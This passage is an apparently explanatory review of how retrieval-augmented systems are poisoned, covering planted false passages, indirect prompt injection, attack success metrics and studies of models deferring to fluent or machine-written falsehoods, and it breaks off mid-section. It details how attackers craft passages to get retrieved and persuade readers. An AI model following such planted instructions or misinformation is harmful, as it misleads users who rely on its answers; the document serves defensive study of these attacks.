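# How language models' preferences for machine-written, repeated and emotional text are used to mislead retrieval-augmented systems

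## How a retrieval-augmented system answers, and how it is poisoned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up passages of text and a language model uses them to answer a question. Lewis and Perez (2020) introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* as a way to combine the knowledge a model absorbs into its parameters during training with a searchable index of Wikipedia. The combined system produced more specific and more factual text than a comparable model that used only its parameters. An operator can also update a RAG system by changing the passages, without changing the model. Search assistants such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews use the method.

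But anyone who can add a passage to the collection can try to change the system's answers. Security researchers call this poisoning. Researchers have proposed four tendencies in language models that might make a planted falsehood more persuasive: a preference for machine-written text, for claims that are repeated or seem to have majority support, for emotional wording, and for promised rewards. How much an attacker could gain from each tendency depends on which part of the system it affects.

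### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks what year the tramway opened in Varnholt, an invented town. The true answer is 1931, and a wiki page, a museum's website and a few forum posts mention the tramway. These texts, along with perhaps millions of others on unrelated subjects, make up the *corpus*.

The *retriever* selects the passages that look most relevant. A typical one turns the question Q into a list of numbers, an embedding vector, and does the same for every passage T, using encoders whose training gives texts on the same subject similar vectors. It then scores each passage:

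S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes the same one), and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the dot product. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores, the "top k". Poisoning experiments usually set k to 5. The score does not measure whether a passage is true, so a page that gives the wrong year for the tramway can score as high as one that gives the right year.

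The system then puts the question, the k passages and the operator's standing instructions into a single prompt and sends it to the *reader*, the language model that writes the answer.

The reader may already be able to answer a question from training, without a passage. What it can answer this way is its *parametric knowledge*. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when a passage disagrees with that knowledge or with another passage; *MRAG* (2024), a paper on questions whose answers change over time, describes both kinds. Conflicts between a passage and parametric knowledge are common even without an attacker. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) put benchmark questions to three open models without any documents, then compared their answers with the documents. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries used throughout this literature,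 the model's answer conflicted with the document in 54% of cases for Llama2-7B and 39% for the larger Mixtral-8x7B. On a set of questions about news stories, the figures were 82% and 78%. Those models are old and small, and a current one would presumably do better on well-known facts. A reader that always kept its own answer would be very hard to poison, but it would defeat the purpose of retrieval, which is to correct the reader.

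Researchers use *preference* to mean a reader's measured tendency, when sources conflict, to follow one kind of passage over another, or a passage over parametric knowledge. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) measured this using only questions that every model under test repeatedly answered correctly unaided. Without this filter, a wrong answer might only show that the model never knew the right one. The experimenters then showed each model a synthetic passage supporting a wrong option and sorted the answers into those that followed parametric knowledge, those that followed the passage, and everything else. Earlier experiments created conflicts by substitution. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) credits Longpre and colleagues with a 2021 method that replaces the name in a supporting document with a different name.

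A preference measured in one setting may not hold in another. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) reviews such experiments and reports that models may favour a passage they are given over their own knowledge, and that the relevance, length and number of passages all affect the result. A study therefore has to control for all three before it can attribute a model's preference to writing style.

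### Who can plant a passage

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), whose framing most later work follows, lists several ways to plant a false passage without breaking into the system itself. An attacker can edit Wikipedia, post false news, put up a website or, as an insider, add a file to a company's private knowledge base. The paper cites an estimate, which its source calls conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that many systems automatically refresh their corpora from forums, code repositories and social media, so the operator's own crawler may collect the poisoned passage. In the tramway example, a single post on a transport forum giving the year as 1947 might be enough.

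The attacker's assumed knowledge varies from paper to paper. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can neither read the corpus nor query the reader. In their "black-box" setting, the attacker has no access to the retriever either. Their "white-box" setting gives the attacker the retriever's parameters, which is plausible when the operator uses a publicly available retriever. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also assume that the attacker knows the correct answer, since anyone can get it by asking the system beforehand.

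In both of these papers, the attacker knows the exact wording of a question in advance and writes each passage for that one question. This assumption deserves more suspicion. Chen and colleagues compared twelve earlier attack variants and found that every one needed at least one of the following: the user's exact question, its topic, sight of the corpus, access to the retriever, or the ability to insert a trigger into the user's query. They designed their own attack to need none of these. Some evidence suggests that the exact wording is not critical. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%, though they planted five passages per question.

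Attackers can also aim to make the system give a specific false answer, such as 1947, stop it from answering at all with "jamming" passages, or slant what it tells people about a contested topic. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, that recent work has been moving from isolated factual answers towards steering viewpoints. Most measurements still concern specific false answers to closed questions, largely because those are the easiest to score.

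### The two conditions

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. Under the *retrieval condition*, the passage must be among the top k passages retrieved for the target question. Under the *generation condition*, it must lead the reader to give the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, since a passage that only repeats the question will rank very highly but won't lead the reader to the attacker's answer. They therefore joined two pieces of text, one that makes the passage resemble the question and one, written by a language model, that supports the false answer.

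In their tests on Natural Questions, the attack worked best when the attacker's passages both resembled the question and made the false claim. Those passages took 96% of the top five places, and the attack succeeded on 97% of questions. Passages with only the false claim took 48% of the places and succeeded on 69% of questions. Passages that only resembled the question took all of the places but succeeded on 3% of questions.

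That last figure, the paper's main result, comes from a test with 100 target questions, a corpus of 2,681,468 clean passages, and PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, as the reader. Other readers of that generation, including GPT-4, gave rates between 88% and 97%. A larger corpus offered little protection, because a planted passage competes only with the few texts relevant to its question. With about 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rate was still 95%.

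The attackers added five passages per question and the retriever returned five, so the reader usually saw almost nothing except the attacker's text. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 Natural Questions queries in an unpoisoned system and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer, so five planted passages easily outnumber the correct ones. The 97% is therefore a historical benchmark for an attacker who controls nearly all of the context, and we can infer rather little from it about the effect of a single false passage among genuine ones.

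The two conditions suggest a simple way of breaking down an attack's success:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(false answer | retrieved)

The terms on the right are the *retrieval rate* and the *conditional success rate*. If the retriever brings up the false tramway passage 90% of the time, and the reader answers 1947 in 60% of those cases, the attack succeeds in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of attempts. The four proposed tendencies mainly affect the conditional success rate, since they concern what a reader does with text it has already received, but they also have some effect on the retrieval rate. If a more emotional version of the passage raised the conditional success rate to 70% but resembled the question less, so that the retrieval rate fell to 70%, the attack would succeed in 49% of attempts, down from 54%.

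Measured success rates can be split in the same way, into how often the retriever returns the planted passage and how often the reader then gives a false answer. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks with one planted passage per question and five more recent readers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned the PoisonedRAG passage 99% of the time, and the readers, on average, gave an unambiguously false answer in 50.9% of those cases, for an overall rate of about 50%. AuthChain, a later attack that adds signs of authority to its claim, had almost the same success once retrieved (51.5%), but its passage was retrieved only 73% of the time, for an overall rate of about 38%. AuthChain did worse overall because the readers saw its passage less often, not because they found it less convincing.

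The conditional success rate also depends on the model that reads the passage and the system around it. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tested five families of attack against six readers and found that the outcome depended more on the reader than on the attack. gpt-5-mini mostly declined to answer, while several open-weight models often repeated the planted claim. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) kept the language model fixed and changed the system around it. With one planted passage for each of 921 questions, success rates across four designs differed by nearly 58 percentage points.

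### Counting a success

The *attack success rate* is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the reader's output, and checked this method by hand. The automatic and manual rates were close, though for GPT-4 they were 97% and 92%.

Checking for the target string can overcount successful attacks, because a reader can mention an answer in order to reject it. For example, "One source gives 1947, but the town's records show 1931" contains the target, 1947, but correctly rejects it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same saved answers by string match and with a second language model as judge. They planted one passage per question and used the small model Llama-3-8B as reader. On Natural Questions, 64 of 100 answers contained the target,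 but the judge classed only 42 as clearly endorsing it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the counts were 60 and 35. The judge marked some answers as uncertain, so the lower counts are not exact, but the gaps are still large.

Target strings can also appear in answers when no passage is poisoned. For example, a clean answer might mention that the tramway opened in 1931 and closed in 1947. Of those 60 HotpotQA answers, 14 were to questions for which the reader had already produced the target string from clean passages. The product formula above excludes these cases because it counts only false answers given after the planted passage is retrieved. An experiment needs a run without the poison to detect them.

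String matching can also undercount successful attacks. Some researchers use a stricter rule that counts an attack as successful only if the response contains the target answer and does not contain the correct one. Wang and colleagues give a case where the correct answer was "midpiece" and the false one was "head and midpiece". The system endorsed the false answer outright, but the attack counted as a failure under this rule because "head and midpiece" contains "midpiece".

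For these reasons, many recent papers use a language model as judge. This seems to work reasonably well. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the judge's verdict matched the majority of three human annotators on 285 of 300 answers. Dahal and Xiong found agreement on 64 of the 69 answers on which their judge gave a definite verdict, but it gave no definite verdict on another 26.

Published rates therefore do not always measure the same thing. *GuardRAG* (2026) uses string matching across all the test questions, so its rate is the product of the retrieval rate and the conditional success rate. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) uses a judge and counts success only when the poisoned passage has reached the top k, so it reports only the conditional success rate. The same 80% rate in both papers would describe attacks of different strength.

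### Evidence and instructions

A planted passage can mislead a reader in two ways. It can offer false evidence, such as a claim, attributed to the museum, that the tramway opened in 1947. Or it can contain an instruction about what to answer, which the reader follows instead of treating it as evidence. This second method is called *indirect prompt injection*. It is possible because the reader receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as text in one prompt.

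Zou and colleagues compared their method, which plants false evidence, with planting instructions. On Natural Questions, instructions succeeded on 62% of target questions and false evidence on 97%. Part of that difference comes from retrieval, because the passages with instructions took only 73% of the top five places. On HotpotQA, where they took 99%, instructions succeeded on 93% of questions and false evidence on 99%. So when the instructions were retrieved, they worked nearly as well as false evidence on the models of that time. Zou and colleagues argue that instructions are easier to detect, and cite earlier studies in which detectors caught them with few false alarms.

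It is not always clear whether a passage is making a claim or giving an instruction. A statement that every other source on the tramway is out of date is formally a claim about the evidence, but it comes close to telling the reader what to ignore. The promise of a reward is also hard to classify, since it gives the reader no information about trams. The success rate of such an attack cannot alone show whether the reader accepted the claim as credible or simply followed an instruction.

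## When a model believes a plain false passage

A planted passage may not need any special cue to work. If a model repeats 90% of the plainly written falsehoods it reads, emotional wording can raise that rate by at most ten percentage points. An experimenter who tested only the emotional version, and saw it succeed 95% of the time, might credit the emotion with nearly all of that success. Any claim about the four tendencies therefore needs a baseline measurement of how often models adopt a false passage that is plainly written.

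In published baselines, models given one false document in the prompt get anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the questions wrong. Much of this variation depends on how reliably the model answers correctly without the document, whether the prompt also contains true evidence, and how directly the document addresses the question.

### A false passage on its own

Early experiments suggested that language models were hard to mislead. Most of these experiments replaced one name with another in a document, and models often ignored the altered documents. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that this was largely because the altered passages were clumsy. One of their substituted passages called London the capital of the USA and then mentioned the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C., which the rest of the passage still suggested.

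The experimenters then had ChatGPT write contrary passages from scratch. Each of eight models first answered questions without documents and wrote out the background it could recall. A model might answer, for example, that Demis Hassabis was the chief scientist of Google DeepMind. The experimenters replaced Hassabis with Jeff Dean and had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting the new answer. A separate classifier checked that each passage supported its answer. The experimenters also dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own recalled background, since the model evidently had no firm answer.

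The models then chose between their original answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain". Xie and colleagues summarised the choices with a *memorization ratio*:

M_R = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

Here f_m is the number of original answers and f_c the number of contrary ones. The ratio excludes "uncertain" replies. PopQA is a set of questions about people, places and works in the Wikidata database, many of them obscure. When both passages in the prompt supported the contrary answer, the models almost always switched to it, with ratios on PopQA of 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 2.6% for Llama2-7B.

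This is better evidence of deference than of gullibility. The experimenters kept questions the models had originally got wrong, so some of the contrary passages were true. GPT-4 answered only 51% of PopQA correctly without documents. One model had named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the contrary passage gave the right one. The prompt also told the models to answer from the evidence, and a model that follows such an instruction is doing what the operator wants.

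Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues avoided the first problem in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) by using questions with established medical answers. Of the questions, 22 were about COVID-19 treatments and 27 were about other remedies, such as duct tape for warts. Human assessors had already classified online documents on each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers gave six models one document at a time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer agreed with the medical consensus. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of the models when the user asked the question neutrally.

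| Document in the prompt | GPT-5, COVID-19 | GPT-5, other remedies | Llama-3 8B, COVID-19 | Llama-3 8B, other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 81.6% | 90.8% | 81.6% |
| Helpful document | 94.8% | 98.7% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| Harmful document | 80.2% | 43.4% | 57.9% | 38.3% |
| Helpful document with its facts inverted | 82.9% | 37.1% | 64.3% | 27.9% |
| False document written from scratch | 31.1% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 0.4% |

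For the last row, a language model wrote each document from the question, its description and the wrong answer. A single such document cut GPT-5's accuracy on the other remedies from 82% to 3%, compared with 43% for harmful documents written by people. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that writing from scratch gives more fluent and confident text because the writer doesn't have to work around an existing page.

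Machine authorship can't be the whole explanation, though. When a language model rewrote harmful documents on the other remedies, GPT-5 answered 56% of the questions correctly, more than it did with the human-written originals. This comparison is rough because the two sets don't match document for document.

The user's wording also affected accuracy. When given a harmful document on one of the other remedies, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 51% of the time if the question leaned towards the truth and 33% if it leaned towards the falsehood.

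All of these rates are based on 49 questions. GPT-5's rate for the other remedies without a document comes from 27 answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 96%. The fall to 3% is much too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences between models could be.

### True evidence beside the false

In a working system, a false passage usually appears alongside genuine ones. When Xie and colleagues gave the models one passage supporting their original answer and one contradicting it, the memorization ratio on PopQA rose to 65% for GPT-4, 58% for Llama2-7B and 43% for ChatGPT. They call this *confirmation bias*, a tendency to favour evidence that agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway.

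The rise alone doesn't show a bias, because an unbiased model given one passage for each side would keep its original answer about half the time. Measured against 50%, GPT-4 had a moderate bias and ChatGPT had none. GPT-4's other results are better evidence of bias. It kept its original answer half the time even when two passages opposed that answer and only one supported it. With one passage on each side, it kept its answer about 80% of the time on questions about the most popular entities. But each model had written the supporting passage itself, so some of its apparent preference for its own knowledge could be a preference for its own prose.

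The number of passages on each side mattered too. GPT-4's ratio rose from 50% with one supporting passage out of three to 91% with two out of three, and ChatGPT's rose from 30% to 86%. When the sides were equal, GPT-4's ratio rose from 65% with one passage each to 75% with two each. The experimenters used human-written passages, such as Wikipedia text, to fill out the larger sets, so the added passages were not purely repetition.

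The order of the passages had a large effect on some models. Llama2-7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when the contrary passage came first, so it strongly favoured the later one. PaLM 2 also leaned towards the later passage, ChatGPT leaned slightly towards the earlier one, and GPT-4 hardly changed. Amirshahi and colleagues likewise found that order made little difference to GPT-4.1 when it read one helpful and one misleading document. They also found that helpful evidence in the prompt could preserve the model's accuracy.

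Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The model answered 74 of them correctly without documents. It then answered each question from three passages, of which none, one, two or all three were false. Yigit-Sert prompted it to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The *parametric override rate* is the share of questions that the model got right unaided but wrong after reading the passages.

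For GPT-4o, this rate was 37.8% with no false passages, 41.9% with one, 45.9% with two and 56.8% with three. Surprisingly, the model lost 28 of its 74 correct answers when given only genuine Wikipedia passages. Yigit-Sert attributes some of this loss to automatic retrieval, which can return noisy or incomplete text. With three false passages, the model lost 42 correct answers, and without the clean condition a reader might have blamed misinformation for all 42 errors. The net difference is 14 questions, or 19 percentage points, compared with about 15 points for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

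That subtraction probably understates the harm, because the false passages also led GPT-4o to state its errors with confidence. Yigit-Sert also scored each wrong answer from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite, and GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers after clean passages averaged at most 0.4, so most of them must have been hedged. One author assigned all these labels by hand, on a small sample.

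The false passages in these experiments were synthetic. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, instead collected Reddit posts about 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates and asked models whether each claim was true. Every retrieval system they tested did worse with the posts than the same model did without them, while human annotators consistently handled the posts better than the systems did. Their results for "misleading" posts can't serve as a baseline because they applied that label to posts that had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. High error rates on those posts therefore partly result from how they chose the posts.

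### Well-known facts and obscure ones

A model is harder to mislead when it holds its own answer firmly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, call this *memory strength*. To measure it, they put the same question to a model in seven different wordings, without documents, and group the answers that agree. The score is

S(Q) = Σ (N(c_i) / n) · log(N(c_i) / n)

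where N(c_i) is the number of answers in group c_i, n is 7, and the sum runs over all the groups. It is 0 when all seven answers agree and falls as they scatter. If a model dated the tramway to 1931 six times and to 1932 once, the score would be −0.41 (using natural logarithms). Seven different years would give −1.95. The score measures consistency and not accuracy, so a model that makes the same mistake seven times also gets 0.

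Li and colleagues then gave each of six models a single sentence stating a contrary answer. Each model kept its original answer more often when its memory of that answer was stronger. The models also kept their answers more often on Natural Questions, which mostly concerns well-known subjects, than on PopQA, which includes many obscure ones.

| Reader | Questions | Kept its own answer | Adopted the contrary answer | Chose "uncertain" |
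|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Natural Questions | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4 | PopQA | 13.3% | 84.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | Natural Questions | 2.0% | 56.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | PopQA | 0.7% | 83.3% | 16.0% |
| Llama2-7B | Natural Questions | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama2-7B | PopQA | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.0% |

Claude 3.5 resisted differently from GPT-4. It hardly ever insisted on its own answer, but on well-known subjects it often declined to choose. An attacker who wants a specific false answer still fails when the model replies "uncertain", but the memorization ratio leaves those replies out. By that measure, Claude 3.5 would score about 3% on Natural Questions and look as credulous as a model that switched almost every time.

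The health experiment suggests that a false document can mislead a model even on questions it answers correctly unaided. Without documents, GPT-5 did about as well on the other remedies as on COVID-19. After it was given one harmful document, it was right 80% of the time on COVID-19 and 43% on the rest. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models specifically to resist COVID-19 misinformation. But the training data may have contained much more about COVID-19, which would strengthen the models' memory of it, and nobody measured memory strength on these questions. The documents also differed, since the COVID-19 ones were news articles and the others came from a general web crawl. That difference can't explain the whole gap, because a large one remained (31% against 3%) with the documents written from scratch.

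Attackers can choose to target obscure facts, such as the opening year of a small-town tramway. A plain false sentence about such a fact usually misleads the model, at least when nothing contradicts it. Any extra effect from majority claims or emotional wording would therefore be easier to detect on well-known facts, where a plain passage often fails.

### Why some plain passages work better

A passage with none of the four cues can still be written well or badly. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) looked for the features that matter. They took real web pages on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded which side it took. They paired each paragraph with at least five from the opposing side and showed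 each pair in both orders. A paragraph's *win rate* is the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

For all five models except GPT-4, a paragraph's win rate rose strongly with its similarity to the question, measured by comparing embedding vectors much as a retriever does. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference for any model, and positive sentiment had only a small effect.

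Correlations like these could reflect other differences between web pages, so Wan and colleagues also edited the paragraphs. As a control, they added a line thanking the reader. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or rewriting the text to sound more objective had no effect or reduced the win rate. Making the paragraph more obviously relevant raised the win rate substantially, even when the edit only stated which question the text was about. These models, all from 2023, largely ignored references and a neutral tone, which readers of the web often treat as signs of credibility.

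Making a passage more relevant to the question can raise both terms in the product formula for an attack's success, because it helps the passage get retrieved and may also help it persuade the model. The passage still has to state the claim, as Zou and colleagues showed with passages that only resembled the question. Questions like the aspartame one are disputed, so a passage can win these contests without the model having accepted a falsehood.

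Restating a claim also worked better than adding detail to it. In experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 kept its own answer on 50% of Natural Questions items after reading one sentence that contradicted it. It kept its answer on only 11% when the passage made the same claim three times in different words, and on 40% when a three-sentence passage added supporting detail instead. The 40% figure comes from a slightly smaller set of questions.

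Polishing the false evidence made a large difference in a more recent experiment. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, at three levels of subtlety, and fabricate evidence for each. Further rounds of revision removed places where the evidence conflicted with well-known facts. The tested models then rated how credible each claim was, giving it a *belief score* from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The models did not answer users' questions, and the experiment included no retriever or genuine evidence.

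GPT-5 gave the subtlest claims an average belief score of 1.94 without evidence. First-draft fabricated evidence lowered the score slightly, to 1.72, so a crude fabrication can be less persuasive than no evidence. Revising the evidence once raised the score to 3.57, and three rounds of revision raised it to 3.91, moving the model from disbelief to near belief.

The paper's headline figure is a 93.0% average rise in belief scores. This is a relative change on a scale that starts at 1, so Qwen2.5-32B's rise from 1.90 to 3.69 counts as a 94% increase. It doesn't mean that the models accepted 93% more falsehoods. It's unclear how much better a careful person would have done. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, and the subtlest claims were so close to real news that they were hard to refute without the original article.

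Ratings also need care because they may not match what a model does. Wan, Wallace and Klein asked models to score paragraphs for persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and the scores had little to do with which paragraphs the models followed. Ratings of a claim might be more reliable than ratings of a paragraph. *The Facade of Truth* offers some evidence that behaviour changed too. Across 800 requests for advice, the fabricated evidence altered 29% of GPT-5's suggestions. A warning about the likely intent behind the evidence brought belief scores back down.

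### Newer and larger models

How much a model knows doesn't fully explain how often it resists a false passage about facts it knows. Larger models tend to know more, which may be why GPT-4 kept its own answer on 50% of Natural Questions in tests by Li and colleagues, compared with 19% for ChatGPT. But the small Llama3.2-3B, which had the weakest memory of the six models, kept its answer on 26%, compared with 3% for the older and much larger Llama2-70B. Differences in training presumably explain that gap. Li and colleagues count it as a defect when a model keeps its own answer, because they want models to follow the context. A security researcher would want models to resist the context, at least when it is false.

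The health results show that a stronger model may have only a small advantage. With a harmful document on COVID-19, GPT-5 was right 80% of the time and Llama-3 8B 58%. On the other remedies, the figures were 43% and 38%, and with false documents written from scratch, both models were almost always wrong. Yigit-Sert's two models were similarly close. Three false passages overrode 57% of GPT-4o's correct answers and 56% of Llama-3.1-8B's, although GPT-4o had more correct answers to begin with.

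*The Facade of Truth* goes further and claims, on weak evidence, that greater size can make models more susceptible. After three rounds of revision, Qwen2.5-72B gave false claims scores that were 4.8% higher on average than Qwen2.5-32B's. But its scores were already higher at the start, and on the subtlest claims its score rose by 1.3 points while the smaller model's rose by 1.8. In the paper's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-3.5, GPT-5's score rose by a larger percentage because it started lower, yet it finished below GPT-3.5's at every level of subtlety.

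The result on reasoning is more convincing because it compares the same model with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Qwen-turbo's score for the subtlest claims rose from 2.09 to 3.36 without reasoning and from 2.03 to 4.05 with it. The proposed explanation is that a reasoning model builds on the premises it is given and gives more weight to coherent evidence. This is plausible but untested, and a result from one model is weak support for a general claim.

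The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the PoisonedRAG passages, which are close to plain ones, still misled the newer reader models about half the time, so an attacker could gain a good deal from a more persuasive passage.

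## Preference for text written by language models

An attacker can have a language model write the false passage, which takes little time or money. This might also make the passage more persuasive, if language models favour machine-written text.

Suppose a reader answers that the Varnholt tramway opened in 1947 after being given a passage written by GPT-4. The reader might itself be GPT-4 and favour its own text (*self-preference*), or it might favour machine-written text from any model. It might have answered 1947 even without the passage, because the passage agrees with its parametric knowledge, as in the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues describe. Or the retriever might rank machine-written text above human-written text (*source bias*), so that the museum's correct date never reaches the reader. Source bias would raise the attacker's retrieval rate, while the other three would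 raise the conditional success rate.

### A generated passage against a retrieved one

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, tested what readers do when a generated passage and a retrieved one disagree. They started with 12,367 questions from Natural Questions and 20,150 from TriviaQA, and prepared two passages for each: the top-ranked Wikipedia passage, about 100 words long, and a background document that a language model wrote from the question alone. Because models tend to write longer passages, the researchers specified a length in the prompt and brought the average lengths to within about 3% of each other.

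The reader first answered each question from each passage separately. Tan and colleagues kept a question only if exactly one of the two answers was correct and each answer appeared word for word in its passage, which suggests that the reader took it from the passage and not from memory. About a fifth of the questions met both conditions. The reader then answered these questions again with both passages in the prompt, in random order. In the main test, the reader was the same model that wrote the generated passage. The table shows how often the reader's final answer exactly matched a correct one.

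| Model | Natural Questions, only generated passage right | Natural Questions, only retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, only generated passage right | TriviaQA, only retrieved passage right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 17.7% | 94.6% | 19.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 14.9% | 94.1% | 18.5% |
| Llama2-13B | 90.2% | 18.6% | 92.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 70.8% | 21.5% | 81.2% | 22.2% |

Each model scored between 71% and 95% when only the passage it had generated was right. When only the retrieved passage was right, each scored between 15% and 22%, even though it had answered all of those questions correctly from the retrieved passage alone.

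These low scores apply only to questions on which the model had written a wrong passage. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, that was 763 questions, or 6% of the original set. On another 1,120 questions, only its generated passage was right. A reader that always trusted the generated passage would have answered 59.5% of these 1,883 questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered about 61.5% correctly. Favouring the generated passage was therefore a fairly sensible policy in this experiment, but it would not be if an attacker had written the passage.

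Tan and colleagues measured the preference itself with a score called *DiffGR*:

DiffGR = (ρ_gen − ρ_ret) / (ρ_gen + ρ_ret)

Here ρ_gen is the share of final answers that match the one the reader gave from the generated passage alone, and ρ_ret is the same for the retrieved passage. If 80 of 100 answers match the generated passage, 15 match the retrieved one and five match neither, DiffGR is 65/95, or 0.68, because the last five are not counted. A score of 1 means the reader always follows the generated passage, 0 means no preference, and −1 means it always follows the retrieved one. On questions where only the retrieved passage is right, a perfect reader would score −1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.66 on such questions from Natural Questions.

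The order of the passages doesn't explain this preference. On a smaller set of these questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.70 when the generated passage came first and 0.67 when it came second. Poor retrieval doesn't explain it either. Llama2-7B scored 0.50 against passages from Contriever, the retriever used in the main test, and 0.47 against passages that people had marked as containing the answer.

The models also favoured text written by other models. As a reader, GPT-4 scored 0.56 with its own passages, 0.48 with GPT-3.5's and 0.34 with Llama2-13B's. Tan and colleagues conclude that models usually favour their own text most. That is hard to establish from these figures, because each pairing of reader and writer had its own set of questions, depending on which passages were wrong. The evidence that models prefer generated passages in general is stronger than the evidence that they prefer their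 own.

### Memory, similarity and completeness

A passage that a model writes from memory will tend to contain the answer the model would give without it, so an apparent preference for generated text could be confirmation bias. To check this, Tan and colleagues asked each model the questions without any passage and kept only those where the unaided answer, the generated passage's answer and the retrieved passage's answer all differed. On the 457 remaining Natural Questions items where only the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 gave the generated passage's answer 68% of the time, the retrieved passage's answer 13% of the time, and its unaided answer less than 1% of the time. DiffGR was 0.68, about the same as before.

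This rules out the simplest version of the explanation. However, a model can give different answers to the same question, and a single unaided reply shows only one of them, so the passage might state another answer that the model was already likely to give. But GPT-3.5 showed nearly as strong a preference for passages by the other three models, which suggests that its own memory contributes little to the preference.

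Similarity to the question seems to matter more. Tan and colleagues measured it partly by the word overlap between the question and the closest sentence in the passage. On the TriviaQA questions where only the retrieved passage was right, this overlap averaged 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones. The researchers then divided the questions into five equal groups by the size of this gap, and found that DiffGR generally rose as the gap widened. In their examples, the more similar passages often repeated the question's phrasing and stated an answer outright, while the less similar ones required the reader to recognise a synonym or draw an inference.

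That is only a correlation. Tan and colleagues tried to vary similarity directly, but they couldn't get models to write passages that answered a question without resembling the question. The editing experiment by Wan, Wallace and Klein is better evidence of cause, because making a paragraph more obviously relevant raised its win rate.

The third explanation is that generated passages are more complete than retrieved ones. Retrieval systems commonly split articles into passages of fixed length, which can begin or end in the middle of a thought, whereas a model asked for 100 words writes a complete passage. Tan and colleagues compared three kinds of generated passage: complete short ones, longer ones cut at the end of a sentence, and longer ones cut wherever the word limit fell. They kept only questions to which all three versions were about equally similar. The table gives DiffGR on questions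 where only the retrieved passage was right.

| Generated passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama2-13B, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama2-13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Cut at the end of a sentence | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Cut at the word limit | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

For Llama2-13B on Natural Questions, cutting the passage at the word limit reduced the preference from about four answers in five to three in five. A broken final sentence made almost no further difference, so the preference apparently depended on whether the passage finished its argument. A language model wrote all three versions, so authorship can't explain these differences. Some preference remained even for the cut passages, and similarity to the question may partly explain it.

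### Paraphrases with the answers swapped

A second experiment reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Earlier studies had found that models used as judges rate their own text higher than text by people or other models. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the same happens when a model reads passages to answer a question.

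They took 1,000 human-written passages from Natural Questions and another 1,000 from MS MARCO, a set of real search queries. GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B each paraphrased every passage. The paraphrases kept the facts but read differently, as a standard measure called *perplexity* showed:

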